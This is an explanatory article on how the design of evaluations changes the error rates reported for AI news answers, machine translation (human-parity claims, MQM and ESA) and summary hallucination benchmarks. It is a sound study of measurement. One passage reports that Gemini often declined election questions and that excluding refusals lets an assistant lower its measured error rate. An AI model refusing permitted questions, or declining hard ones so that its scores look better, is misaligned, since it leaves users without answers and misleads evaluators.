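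Full Fact calls the overall picture "mixed". Models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive ones. But several gave a single answer where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK. The BBC had found the same fault in its first round, when ChatGPT and Perplexity said a rise in the energy price cap applied across the UK, although it did not apply in Northern Ireland.

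Error rates also depend on how a study treats refusals, which is a particular problem for election questions. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* analysed 300 responses to 100 questions, collected from three chatbots before the UK general election of July 2024. Gemini often declined to answer. The EBU study excluded refusals, so an assistant could get a lower error rate by declining difficult questions. This made no practical difference in 2025, when the whole dataset contained 17 refusals, but it would matter a great deal in a comparison with 2024 assistants that refused more often.

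*Introducing NewsBench*, from the AI evaluation company Forum AI, defines error more narrowly than the EBU study but sets a lower severity threshold. It reports that about 30% of responses contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number, attribution or policy detail. The share was about one in three on topics relevant to voters before the US midterm elections. The nearest equivalent in the EBU study is the 48% of answers with a factual inaccuracy of any size, rather than the 45%. The two studies used different questions and models, so the gap between 30% and 48% doesn't measure progress.

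The NewsBench ratings come from AI judges, which Forum AI adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of human experts 86% of the time. If that figure applies to the yes-or-no judgement on factual errors, the judges and the experts differ on 14 of every 100 responses. If those differences all went in one direction, the error rate found by the experts could be as low as 16% or as high as 44%. The differences probably cancel out to some extent, but the agreement figure doesn't show by how much.

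## Machine translation: the claim of human parity and the weight of an error

Researchers have asked people to judge machine translations since the 1960s, and they still disagree about how to do it. In March 2018, a team at Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two other groups had shown the same translations to different raters, under different conditions, and found that the human ones were better. Many evaluators have since adopted a method in which professionals mark every error and points are deducted according to each error's severity.

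### Microsoft's test

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity statistically. A system has reached it if people's scores for its translations of a test set do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same set. This makes the claim testable, but noisy scores make parity easier to reach, and if raters scored at random, a system would usually reach it however bad its translations were.

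The texts came from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where research groups translate the same texts and the organisers rank the results. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, out of context, and used a 0-to-100 slider to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The Microsoft team included deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive workers. It collected three scores for each task, adjusted for each worker's strictness, and used four samples of sentences.

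On the sample with the most ratings, Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a new human translation the team commissioned from a vendor averaged 68.5. On the other three samples, the human translation was slightly ahead, but never significantly. The team didn't pool those samples because pooling could have distorted the adjustment for raters' strictness. With more ratings, the small human lead might have become significant.

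The result also depended on which human translation was used for comparison. WMT's own reference translation averaged only 62.1, so Microsoft's system would have looked better than human against it. The team limited its claim to Chinese–English news and did not suggest that the system was free of mistakes. Of the 500 translated sentences it checked, 7.6% contained a wrong word and 5.5% had words missing.

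### Professional translators and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave professional translators the vendor's translation and the output of Microsoft's best system. Four of them saw the Chinese and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Another four saw only the English and chose the version that read better. Both groups could declare a tie, and both judged some isolated sentences and some whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

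| Question | Unit shown | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred machine | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Sentence | 41% | 9% | 50% | 0.14 |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Article | 52% | 11% | 37% | 0.13 |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 51% | 17% | 32% | 0.13 |
| Which is better English? | Article | 50% | 29% | 22% | 0.32 |

The preference for the human translation is statistically significant in every row except the first. In that row, which comes closest to Microsoft's own test, even professionals leaned slightly towards the machine. When they could read the whole article, they preferred the human translation for meaning.

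One article, about an app, shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". At least two of those names could seem correct in an isolated sentence, and only a reader of the whole article would notice that the name kept changing.

The translators agreed with each other only a little more than chance would produce. Läubli and colleagues attribute this partly to the high quality of the machine's output and partly to their own instructions, which gave no guidance on how serious an error had to be to make a translation "worse". One translator who judged meaning never declared a tie and preferred the machine for 26 of 50 articles, while a colleague declared 15 ties. The translators were probably not careless, since they caught nearly all the nonsense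 translations the researchers had planted.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a problem with the test set. Half of its 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally written in English. WMT had commissioned Chinese translations of them, which Microsoft's system then translated back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the vocabulary of the half originally written in Chinese was 13% more varied. The vendor's translators had worked from the same translated Chinese, and some of their English was poor, including a sentence that begins "Take a look of the astounding architecture".

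Toral's team had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank the vendor's translation, Microsoft's and Google's. The raters judged each article's sentences in order and could see the sentences before and after each one. The team then converted the rankings into a score for each translation, where higher is better.

| Original language | Raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference |
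|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Two professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Three researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (a kappa of 0.25 versus 0.13), though the 0.25 comes from a single pair of professionals. In several cases, the researchers accepted translations that the professionals marked down.

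The most damaging result for the parity claim came from Microsoft's own crowd scores. Toral and colleagues reanalysed them using only the sentences originally written in Chinese, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the machine translation. The crowd workers had therefore noticed a difference, but it didn't show when these scores were combined with those for sentences translated back into English.

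Both re-evaluations changed several things at once, so it is harder to tell how much expertise and context contributed. The sentence-level test of meaning by Läubli's team also used only 208 ratings, so it could have missed a small advantage for human translation. Still, by Microsoft's own definition, the claim of parity held for one mixture of sentences but failed for the half that represented the real task.

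### How MQM weighs an error

A slider score or a preference doesn't show what the rater disliked. *Experts, Errors, and Context*, by Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021), argues that every such judgement is based on errors the rater has noticed, so raters should write them down. It adapts Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from two EU research projects.

The rater reads a translated document one segment at a time, usually a sentence, next to the original. Suppose the original says that a contract ends on 3 May, and the translation has "The contract begins at 3 May". The rater highlights "begins", files it under accuracy as a mistranslation and calls it major. The rater then highlights "at", files it under fluency as a grammatical error and calls it minor. The other main categories are terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. Major errors are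 real mistakes of translation or grammar, minor ones are small imperfections, and a "neutral" mark records a matter of taste. Each mark carries a fixed point penalty.

| Mark | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for separate errors to be marked | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

The contract sentence scores 6. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, so the worst possible score is 25. A segment's score is the average across its raters, and a system's score is the average across segments.

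The weight of 5 for a major error strongly affects the results, and Freitag's team chose it for statistical reasons. They fixed the weight of minor errors at 1 and tried weights for major errors from 1 up to 10, which is the MQM standard's value. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between telling systems apart and keeping their ranking the same when the team resampled the data. This is a sensible way to design a metric, but it doesn't show that readers would accept five clumsy phrases to avoid one false statement.

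Translation A of a two-sentence passage might have six minor errors, such as awkward word order, while Translation B of the same passage has a single major one.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error counts 1 | 6 | 1 | B |
| Minor 1, major 5 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Minor 1, major 10 | 6 | 10 | A |
| Only major errors count | 0 | 1 | A |

The ranking reverses when a major error counts for more than 6 points. Relabeling an error can matter as much as changing its weight. If the rater relabels one of A's six errors as major, A's score under the second rule rises from 6 to 10. The two translations are equally bad when measured by the share of passages that contain any error.

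The same thing happens with real systems whose scores are close. On English–German news, Freitag's team gave the European Commission's eTranslation 2.33 error points per segment and Tencent's system 2.35, but Tencent's was slightly ahead on major errors alone.

### What expert raters changed

Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to translations from WMT's 2020 competition, covering 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English ones. For each language pair, they took ten versions of every text, including two or three by humans. Three professional translators from a pool of six marked each segment. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6, with the whole document in view. The table gives the rank of each human translation among the ten versions.

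| Human translation | WMT's own ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, first | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, first | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, second | 9 (of 9) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

WMT's raters ranked the second Chinese–English human translation below every machine. The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine, with MQM scores of 3.4 and 3.6 against 5.0 for the best system (lower is better). Unlike the professionals, WMT's Chinese–English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese original. Its English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators.

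The two middle columns are therefore the better test of expertise, since they share the same scale and context. The professionals scored more harshly and spread the Chinese–English versions over a wider range. The crowd may have undervalued the paraphrased translation, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag's team suggest that crowd workers mark down whatever departs from a literal rendering.

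Based on the published scores, the human translations would rank highest with any weight of 1 or more for major errors, not only the weight of 5. But if only minor errors counted, the second Chinese–English human translation would rank last of the ten.

The professionals differed in strictness despite their training and a common scheme. The harshest Chinese–English rater gave an average of 6.3 penalty points per segment, and the most lenient gave 3.5. The machines' scores ranged only from 5.0 to 5.9, so a system could have gained or lost several places in the ranking depending on which raters scored it. Freitag's team prevented this by having each rater mark all ten versions of a document.

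### Side-by-side annotation

A rater who marks one translation at a time may flag an error in the first version and overlook the same error in the next. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tried showing raters two translations at once. They used news texts from WMT's 2023 competition and had the same three professionals judge each translation by ordinary MQM, by MQM with two versions side by side, and by choosing the better version.

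When two translations shared an error, Chinese–English raters using ordinary MQM marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time. When they saw the translations side by side, they did so 68% of the time. Agreement between raters on which translation was better also rose, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. These figures are far below the conventional minimum of 0.67, but they measure agreement on single segments. Much of the disagreement averages out over many segments, so the three methods ranked the Chinese–English systems identically.

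The effect on the number of errors depends on which errors are counted. The figures below are sums of the published counts. In the last column, each minor error counts as 1 point and each major error as 5.

| Chinese–English | All errors | Major errors | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MQM | 13,275 | 2,730 | 24,195 |
| Side by side | 9,779 | 3,502 | 23,787 |
| Change | −26% | +28% | −2% |

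Although the translations were the same, someone reporting errors per segment would conclude that they had improved by a quarter, and someone reporting major errors would conclude that they had got worse by more than a quarter. In the side-by-side evaluation, raters marked far fewer style errors and found more mistranslations, some of which they had missed the first time. They also moved some errors from style or terminology to accuracy. The gap in time may have contributed, since they did the ordinary MQM in 2023 and the rest in 2024. For English–German, total errors fell by only 5% and major errors by 7%.

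Song and colleagues also compared a human English–German translation with one by GPT-4. The human version scored better by all three methods. The difference was significant under ordinary MQM (p = 0.04) and in the simple choice (p = 0.03), but not under side-by-side MQM (p = 0.41). By Microsoft's definition, GPT-4 had therefore reached human parity under side-by-side MQM but not under the other two methods, although all three used the same raters and texts.

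### A second pass

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave raters translations already marked for errors. The raters could delete, change or add marks, but did not know whether the existing ones were their own earlier work, a colleague's or a machine's.

| Source of the first marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, Chinese–English | 11% | 8% | 81% | 30% |
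| Same rater, English–German | 10% | 6% | 83% | 41% |
| Another rater, Chinese–English | 25% | 13% | 62% | 59% |
| Another rater, English–German | 21% | 12% | 67% | 55% |

After a colleague reviewed the first rater's work, a translation had about a third more marked errors than before, even though the colleague had removed a fifth to a quarter of the original marks. Raters who reviewed their own work also added many more marks than they removed. Professional translators evidently miss many errors on a first reading, so a count from a single pass is probably too low by the raters' own standards.

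Second passes also increased agreement between raters. Riley and colleagues compared marks from separate groups, so raters could not agree by copying each other. When both groups had gone through a second pass, they agreed more often on which translation was better or that the two were equal. Agreement rose from 57% to as much as 66% of comparisons for English–German, and from 53% to 57% for Chinese–English.

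However, a second rater can be too trusting of existing error marks. The researchers added false major-error marks where none of the three original raters had found anything wrong. Raters left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one rater left 79% unchanged.

Machines can supply the first pass without extra human time, and raters who started from machine marks agreed better with the twice-checked human marks. But people marked 2.7 times as many errors as the machines did. In a later review of such tools, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) still describe accurate error detection as a persistent challenge.

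### Error Span Annotation

MQM is slow and needs trained experts, who are scarce for many languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lighter method, ESA. The rater highlights each error and labels it minor or major, but doesn't choose a category. With the highlights still visible, the rater then scores the segment from 0 to 100. ESA ranks systems by this score rather than by a sum of penalties, partly because MQM penalties grow with length, so a paragraph twice as long with the same density of errors gets twice the penalty.

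In a trial on English–German translations from WMT 2023, a typical rater took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. ESA and a fresh round of MQM each ordered 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same way as WMT's original MQM ratings. Raters agreed with each other more under ESA (a correlation of 0.48, against 0.28 for MQM), though the comparison is a little unfair because the two MQM groups had used different software. When raters repeated their own work two months later, ESA was more consistent than MQM on one measure of correlation and less consistent on another.

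For the trial's MQM ratings, Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals with MQM experience, who marked 0.53 errors per segment. WMT's original raters had marked 3.37 on the same translations, more than six times as many. Both groups called about a third of their errors major, so the severity labels do not explain the gap. Despite the gap, the two sets of ratings rank the systems in nearly the same order. MQM error counts from different groups of raters are evidently not comparable, even when the raters are all experienced and follow the same scheme.

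### Are MQM and ESA good enough to be the standard?

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods have become too crude for the best systems. They object that MQM has too many overlapping categories, that two severity levels are too few, and that a single score favours accuracy over good style. They also worry that raters work too fast. Their alternative, RATE, has fewer categories, five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

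Thirteen professional translators used RATE, with no time pressure, to evaluate eight Russian versions of English texts from WMT 2024, one of them by a human. A group of less specialised in-house evaluators used ESA on the same versions.

| Raters and method | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Human rank, weighted errors | Human rank, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 1 | 3 |
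| In-house evaluators, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 4 | 3 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 3 | 1 |

The first two groups used almost the same procedure, yet one marked five times as many errors as the other. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the choice of method, and the sixfold gap between MQM groups supports this. Their evidence for RATE is weaker, because no group used both methods. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had found, plus many others. Some of the additional errors must be real ones that hurried people missed, but others may be faults that few readers would mind, and we can't tell how many are of each kind from the count alone.

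Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose system was one of the eight systems compared. Yandex's system ranked third for fluency and sixth for accuracy, so it benefits from a method that gives fluency more weight.

In *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation*, Iakivchuk (2026) suspects that professional raters apply incompatible severity scales. Iakivchuk, who works for the translation company Smartling, trained a model to predict whether a rater would find no error, a minor error or a major error in a segment. Iakivchuk then split new segments by whether the model had matched the rater, and trained a new model on each group. The model trained on matches was right on 91% of similar segments but only 21% of mismatches. The model trained on mismatches was right on 53% of mismatches and 15% of matches.

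The idea is plausible, and it fits what the translators did in 2018, when they had no guidance on severity. But the split could produce much of this pattern. In the second group, the first model's answer is always wrong, because the group was defined that way. A model that learned only to avoid that answer could guess between the two remaining labels and be right about half the time.

### Human references at WMT since 2023

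Kocmi's team report that the human translation ranked first in only two of eight language pairs in WMT's 2023 general evaluation, where raters gave overall scores without marking errors. For English–German, these raters put the human translation in the second group of systems, while WMT's MQM raters put it clearly first. The MQM raters classed 60% of its errors as faults of fluency or style. Kocmi's team suggest that overall scores are more sensitive to such faults, which mostly count as minor under MQM.

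The 2024 English–Russian results are also hard to summarise. On the sample Popov's team used, the overall scores from WMT's raters put seven of the eight versions in one group and the remaining version in another. The slower professional translators drew finer distinctions. They ranked the human version first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind a system from the translation company Dubformer and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Whether the human version was better overall than those two depends on how much fluency and accuracy each count, and a buyer might reasonably weigh them differently for a contract and for a novel.

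The qualification "this human translation" is necessary because human translations vary a good deal. Under MQM in 2021, the three English–German human versions scored 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 penalty points, and the best machine version scored 2.02. The gap between the best and worst human versions was slightly larger than the gap between the worst human version and the machine version.

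## Unsupported claims in AI summaries

Unlike a translation, a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so raters who check summaries for errors usually ask whether the source supports each statement. Researchers call an unsupported statement a hallucination even if it is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. If a summary of that passage describes water as odourless, the statement is a hallucination, even though it is correct.

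Raters don't have to research outside facts if they judge only whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. *TRUE* (2022), which combines 11 hand-labelled datasets, uses this standard on the grounds that judgements about truth in general depend on a person's knowledge and beliefs. But raters still have to decide how far a paraphrase may stray from the source, and whether a harmless addition counts as an error.

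### The error types in FRANK

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted unsupported statements into seven types and used them to label 2,250 machine-written summaries of news stories. They illustrate the types with a short article, which reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could show successful trials. The article also says that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

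| Type of error | Faulty statement in a summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019 | The action |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | The person or thing involved |
| Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | The time, place or manner |
| Coreference | "They" think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year | Nobody for "they" to refer to |
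| Discourse link | Scientists held trials and then sequenced the DNA | The order or causal link |
| Out of article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | Not in the article |
| Grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" | Too garbled to check |

In a study by Pagnoni and colleagues, three crowd workers judged each sentence and chose a type for any error. A sentence counted as faulty if at least two of them thought so, and one faulty sentence was enough to fail the summary. The workers agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was faulty (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58), but less well on the type of error when all three had found one (0.39). The researchers had also tried having raters score whole summaries, and found that they agreed less.

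FRANK records the type of an error but not its severity, so it has no equivalent of MQM's penalty points. By this method, 43% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles were faulty, compared with 92% of those from XSum, another news collection. XSum's creators used the first sentence of each article as the model summary and the rest as the source, which may explain part of the gap. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, noticed that the first sentence often contains facts missing from the rest, such as people's first names. A system trained on such pairs presumably learns to add details that are not in the source.

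Wang and colleagues put each article's first sentence back before asking raters to judge XSum summaries by a newer system, BART. Only 51.5% of these summaries failed. BART was probably better than the systems in FRANK, but with the first sentence restored, details found only there also no longer counted as errors.

### True additions in FaithBench

FaithBench has separate labels for additions that readers might not mind. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked suspect wording in summaries by ten language models current in 2024. A statement is "unwanted" if the source contradicts it, or if it is neither supported by the source nor true. It is "benign" if it clearly goes beyond the source but common knowledge or simple reasoning supports it, so a reader would accept it. "Questionable" is for cases where people could reasonably disagree, such as "almost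 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes. A summary with no marks is "consistent".

FaithBench's annotators found it hard to separate benign additions from unwanted ones. One source passage listed the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without mentioning that it was a film. A summary called it a film, and the annotators labelled this benign. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020, in every province of China and more than two dozen other countries. A summary referred to cases "of the disease", and the annotators labelled this unwanted because the passage did not specify a disease. Both additions are true, and most readers in 2020 would have understood that the cases were of a disease. FaithBench defines an unsupported addition as unwanted only if it is also untrue, so "disease" looks benign under that definition.

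The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements, and were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0 in the first round. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign summaries counted as consistent. The higher figures show that the annotators could settle many of their differences through discussion, which is easier than applying the labels the same way when working alone.

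Each summary then takes the worst label given to anything in it, with "questionable" ranked worse than "benign". This order is debatable, since a questionable statement may not be a hallucination. Each model therefore has three possible error rates, depending on the severity threshold. The table shows five of the ten models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
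|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (joint 2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (joint 7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5) | 59% (4) | 66% (joint 2) |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7) | 74% (7) | 79% (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks slightly ahead of Gemini if only unwanted statements count as errors. If every addition counts, it falls well behind Gemini and also behind the much smaller Phi-3-mini. In 21% of Claude's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. A news agency that wants nothing in a summary beyond the original text might therefore reject Claude, while a student looking for a helpful explanation might prefer it.

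These rates are far higher than the models' usual ones because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries had divided automatic detectors. The percentages also correspond to only 61 summaries per model, so the gap between Claude and Phi-3-mini in the last column is three summaries.

### How TRUE turned ratings into labels

TRUE converts every dataset to yes-or-no labels so that researchers can test automatic detectors on all of them. The paper acknowledges that finer error categories had helped translation researchers, who adopted them only after years of progress. In 2022, summarisers still made so many mistakes that a simple label seemed more useful. By the same reasoning, finer labels such as FaithBench's become more useful as summarisers improve.

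Two of the datasets, SummEval and QAGS-C, both contain summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, but their hallucination rates under TRUE are very different. SummEval comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), and QAGS-C comes from Wang's team.

| | SummEval | QAGS-C |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,600, by 16 systems | 235, by one system |
| Raters used by TRUE | Three experts | Three crowd workers |
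| Task | Score the whole summary's consistency from 1 to 5 | Judge each sentence as consistent or not |
| A summary passes if | All three experts give it a 5 | A majority passes every sentence |
| Hallucination rate | 18.4% | 51.9% |

The rule for combining ratings cannot explain why SummEval's rate is lower. TRUE fails a SummEval summary if even one expert gives it 4 out of 5, but uses a majority rule for QAGS-C. Fabbri and colleagues published the SummEval ratings, so anyone can recalculate the rate. Any looser rule for SummEval, such as requiring a 5 from only two of the three experts, would give 18.4% or less. Failing a QAGS-C sentence whenever any worker objected would give 51.9% or more. Using the same rule for both datasets would therefore leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

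Checking summaries sentence by sentence can raise the reported error rate, because a summary fails if any of its sentences does. CNN and Daily Mail summaries average about three sentences. If each sentence independently had a 22% chance of failing, about 52% of three-sentence summaries would fail. People may also notice more errors when they examine one sentence at a time than when they give an overall score, although no one has tested this on the same summaries with the same raters.

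Differences between the summaries probably account for much of the gap. Some of SummEval's systems only copy sentences from the article, which leaves little room for unsupported claims. QAGS-C contains only the output of Bottom-Up Summarization, a system that rewrites its source. Pagnoni and colleagues tested the same system in FRANK under the same rule, which fails a summary if it has even one sentence that most raters judged faulty. The system's failure rate was 62%, compared with 23% to 74% for the four other systems tested on the same articles. The choice of system could therefore move the rate by 51 points under the same rule and on the same articles, more than the 33-point gap between SummEval and QAGS-C.

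Even for the same system, Bottom-Up Summarization, the error rate is 62% in FRANK and 52% in QAGS-C. The two datasets used different articles, workers and instructions. QAGS-C's instructions told workers to fail any ungrammatical sentence, while FRANK's allowed minor grammatical slips. This should have made the QAGS-C rate higher, so something else must have outweighed it.

The SummEval scores show how much the choice of raters can matter. Fabbri and colleagues print three summaries of a story about a Queen's Guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace.

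| Summary | Experts' average for consistency | Crowd workers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and readable | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Says it was "caught on camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Under TRUE's rule, the first and third summaries pass. If TRUE had used the five crowd workers and required a 5 from each, all three would have failed. The crowd also scored the summary with the absurd claim higher than the one whose only fault was stuttering. The experts gave the stuttering summary full marks for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, but a QAGS-C worker following the rule on grammar would probably have failed it.

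### Two models reopen the old labels

Human raters can also misapply their own standard. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) looked for mistaken labels in four other TRUE datasets. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, did the same for SummEval and QAGS-C. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every summary for information the article did not support, give a reason, and quote the first unsupported words.

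The two models and the original label all agreed on about 85% of SummEval summaries and 83% of QAGS-C summaries, leaving 242 conflicts in SummEval and 41 in QAGS-C. Two people separately reviewed the first 100 SummEval conflicts and all the QAGS-C ones. They agreed on 83% and 88% respectively, then discussed the rest. The following counts come from the published percentages.

| Original label | SummEval: overturned | QAGS-C: overturned |
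|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 56 of 61 | 16 of 17 |
| Hallucinated | 22 of 39 | 6 of 24 |

The reviewers nearly always overturned a pass but upheld many original flags. As a result, the hallucination rate in QAGS-C rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. Atasoy and colleagues give a new rate of 20.5% for SummEval, but this accounts for only the 100 conflicts they reviewed. If the other 142 followed the same pattern, the rate would be about 23.5%.

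One explanation is that the original raters missed errors. Re-annotation experiments with MQM showed that professional translators do miss them, and a model that points to the exact words can help a reviewer find a real mistake. Atasoy and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that models detect subtle inconsistencies that even several experts overlook. The QAGS-C comparison is weaker evidence for that suggestion, because the paper describes the original raters as crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, not experts.

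The design of the review makes it hard to tell how many of the new labels are better. The reviewers were the paper's first and last authors, and they saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations before deciding. They had no special training and applied their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote among five labels decided the result, and two of those labels came from the models.

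The reviewers also favoured flags over passes. When one model flagged a summary that the other model and the original label had passed, the reviewers upheld the flag in 29 of 34 cases. When one model passed a summary that the other two had flagged, they upheld the pass in only 1 of 23. This is close to an "any rater" rule, under which a single flag is enough to count a summary as faulty. The flags may have been more persuasive because a model can quote the words it objects to but has nothing comparable to show when it passes a summary.

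Much of the 83% to 88% agreement would also be expected by chance, because the reviewers chose "hallucinated" so often. If each reviewer chose it about as often as it appears in the final labels, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.57 for both datasets. The reviewers had also read the same explanations, which could have led them to the same mistakes.

A better test would have hidden the models' reasons from some reviewers and included some false claims of error, as Riley's team did with translators. It would also have sampled summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, because all three can be wrong together. Without these checks, the rise in the models' scores is partly circular. Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96% after people who had read its arguments revised the answers.

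### Labelling without human raters

Developers often test hallucination detectors on examples labelled by software instead of human raters. Valjakka and colleagues studied this practice in question answering, where the source may be a reference answer of only a word or two. If the reference answer is "Paris", almost any full sentence goes beyond it. Raters of summaries are usually looking for unsupported additions, but in question answering, counting additions as errors penalises correct answers for being informative.

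The gap between GPT-5.4's two results for Mistral-7B, 59% and 99%, also appears in other models' answers, and other kinds of software widen the range further. The table gives the share of answers labelled as hallucinated, calculated using the published differences from the human labels. An entailment model judges whether one text follows from another. BERTScore compares the meaning of two texts, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share.

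| Labelling method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, counting false or contradicted claims | 45% | 38% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, same definition | 47% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, counting anything beyond the reference | 81% | 79% | 99% |
| Entailment model | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| BERTScore | 44% | 50% | 47% |
| ROUGE-L | 30% | 31% | 28% |

The choice of method also changes the ranking. The human annotator found the lowest error rate in Gemma and the highest in Mistral. ROUGE-L reverses their order, though by only three points. BERTScore's overall rates are fairly close to the human annotator's, but it ranks Gemma last.

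To check that extra detail was causing false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues took 138 answers that two people had judged correct and cut each down to its core. Using the stricter definition, GPT-5-mini flagged 53% of the full answers and 23% of the shortened ones. In another experiment, changing the definition altered about a third of GPT-5-mini's labels, while rewriting the instructions in more detail with the same definition altered 4% to 10%.

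The study compares labels, not detectors, but it gives good reason to doubt existing rankings of detectors. One published test of a detector counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3, while others require 0.5. An answer that scores 0.4 is therefore correct in the first test and a hallucination in the others. A detector would also lose points for correctly recognising a true elaboration that had been labelled an error.

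### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

The best-known public ranking of summaries also relies on software. The AI company Vectara gives language models the same short passages to summarise and uses its own detection model, HHEM, to judge whether each summary is consistent with its passage. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries judged inconsistent. As in TRUE, summaries are judged on whether the source supports them, not on whether they are true.

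In 2024, the leaderboard took more than a third of its passages from two fact-checking datasets and most of the rest from news collections, including SummEval and FRANK. Some passages were easy to misread. One described "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, and then *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed Disclosure's song on Taylor's album. Such passages are useful as a stress test, but the error rate they produce may be a poor guide to how often a model would misreport an ordinary document.

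Most of FaithBench's passages, which come from the leaderboard, are between 106 and 380 words long. Bao and colleagues expected longer passages to cause more hallucinations, but some models did worse on short ones, often because they padded the summary with extra information. These results may not carry over to a 50-page report, where leaving out or mixing up details is probably a bigger danger than padding.

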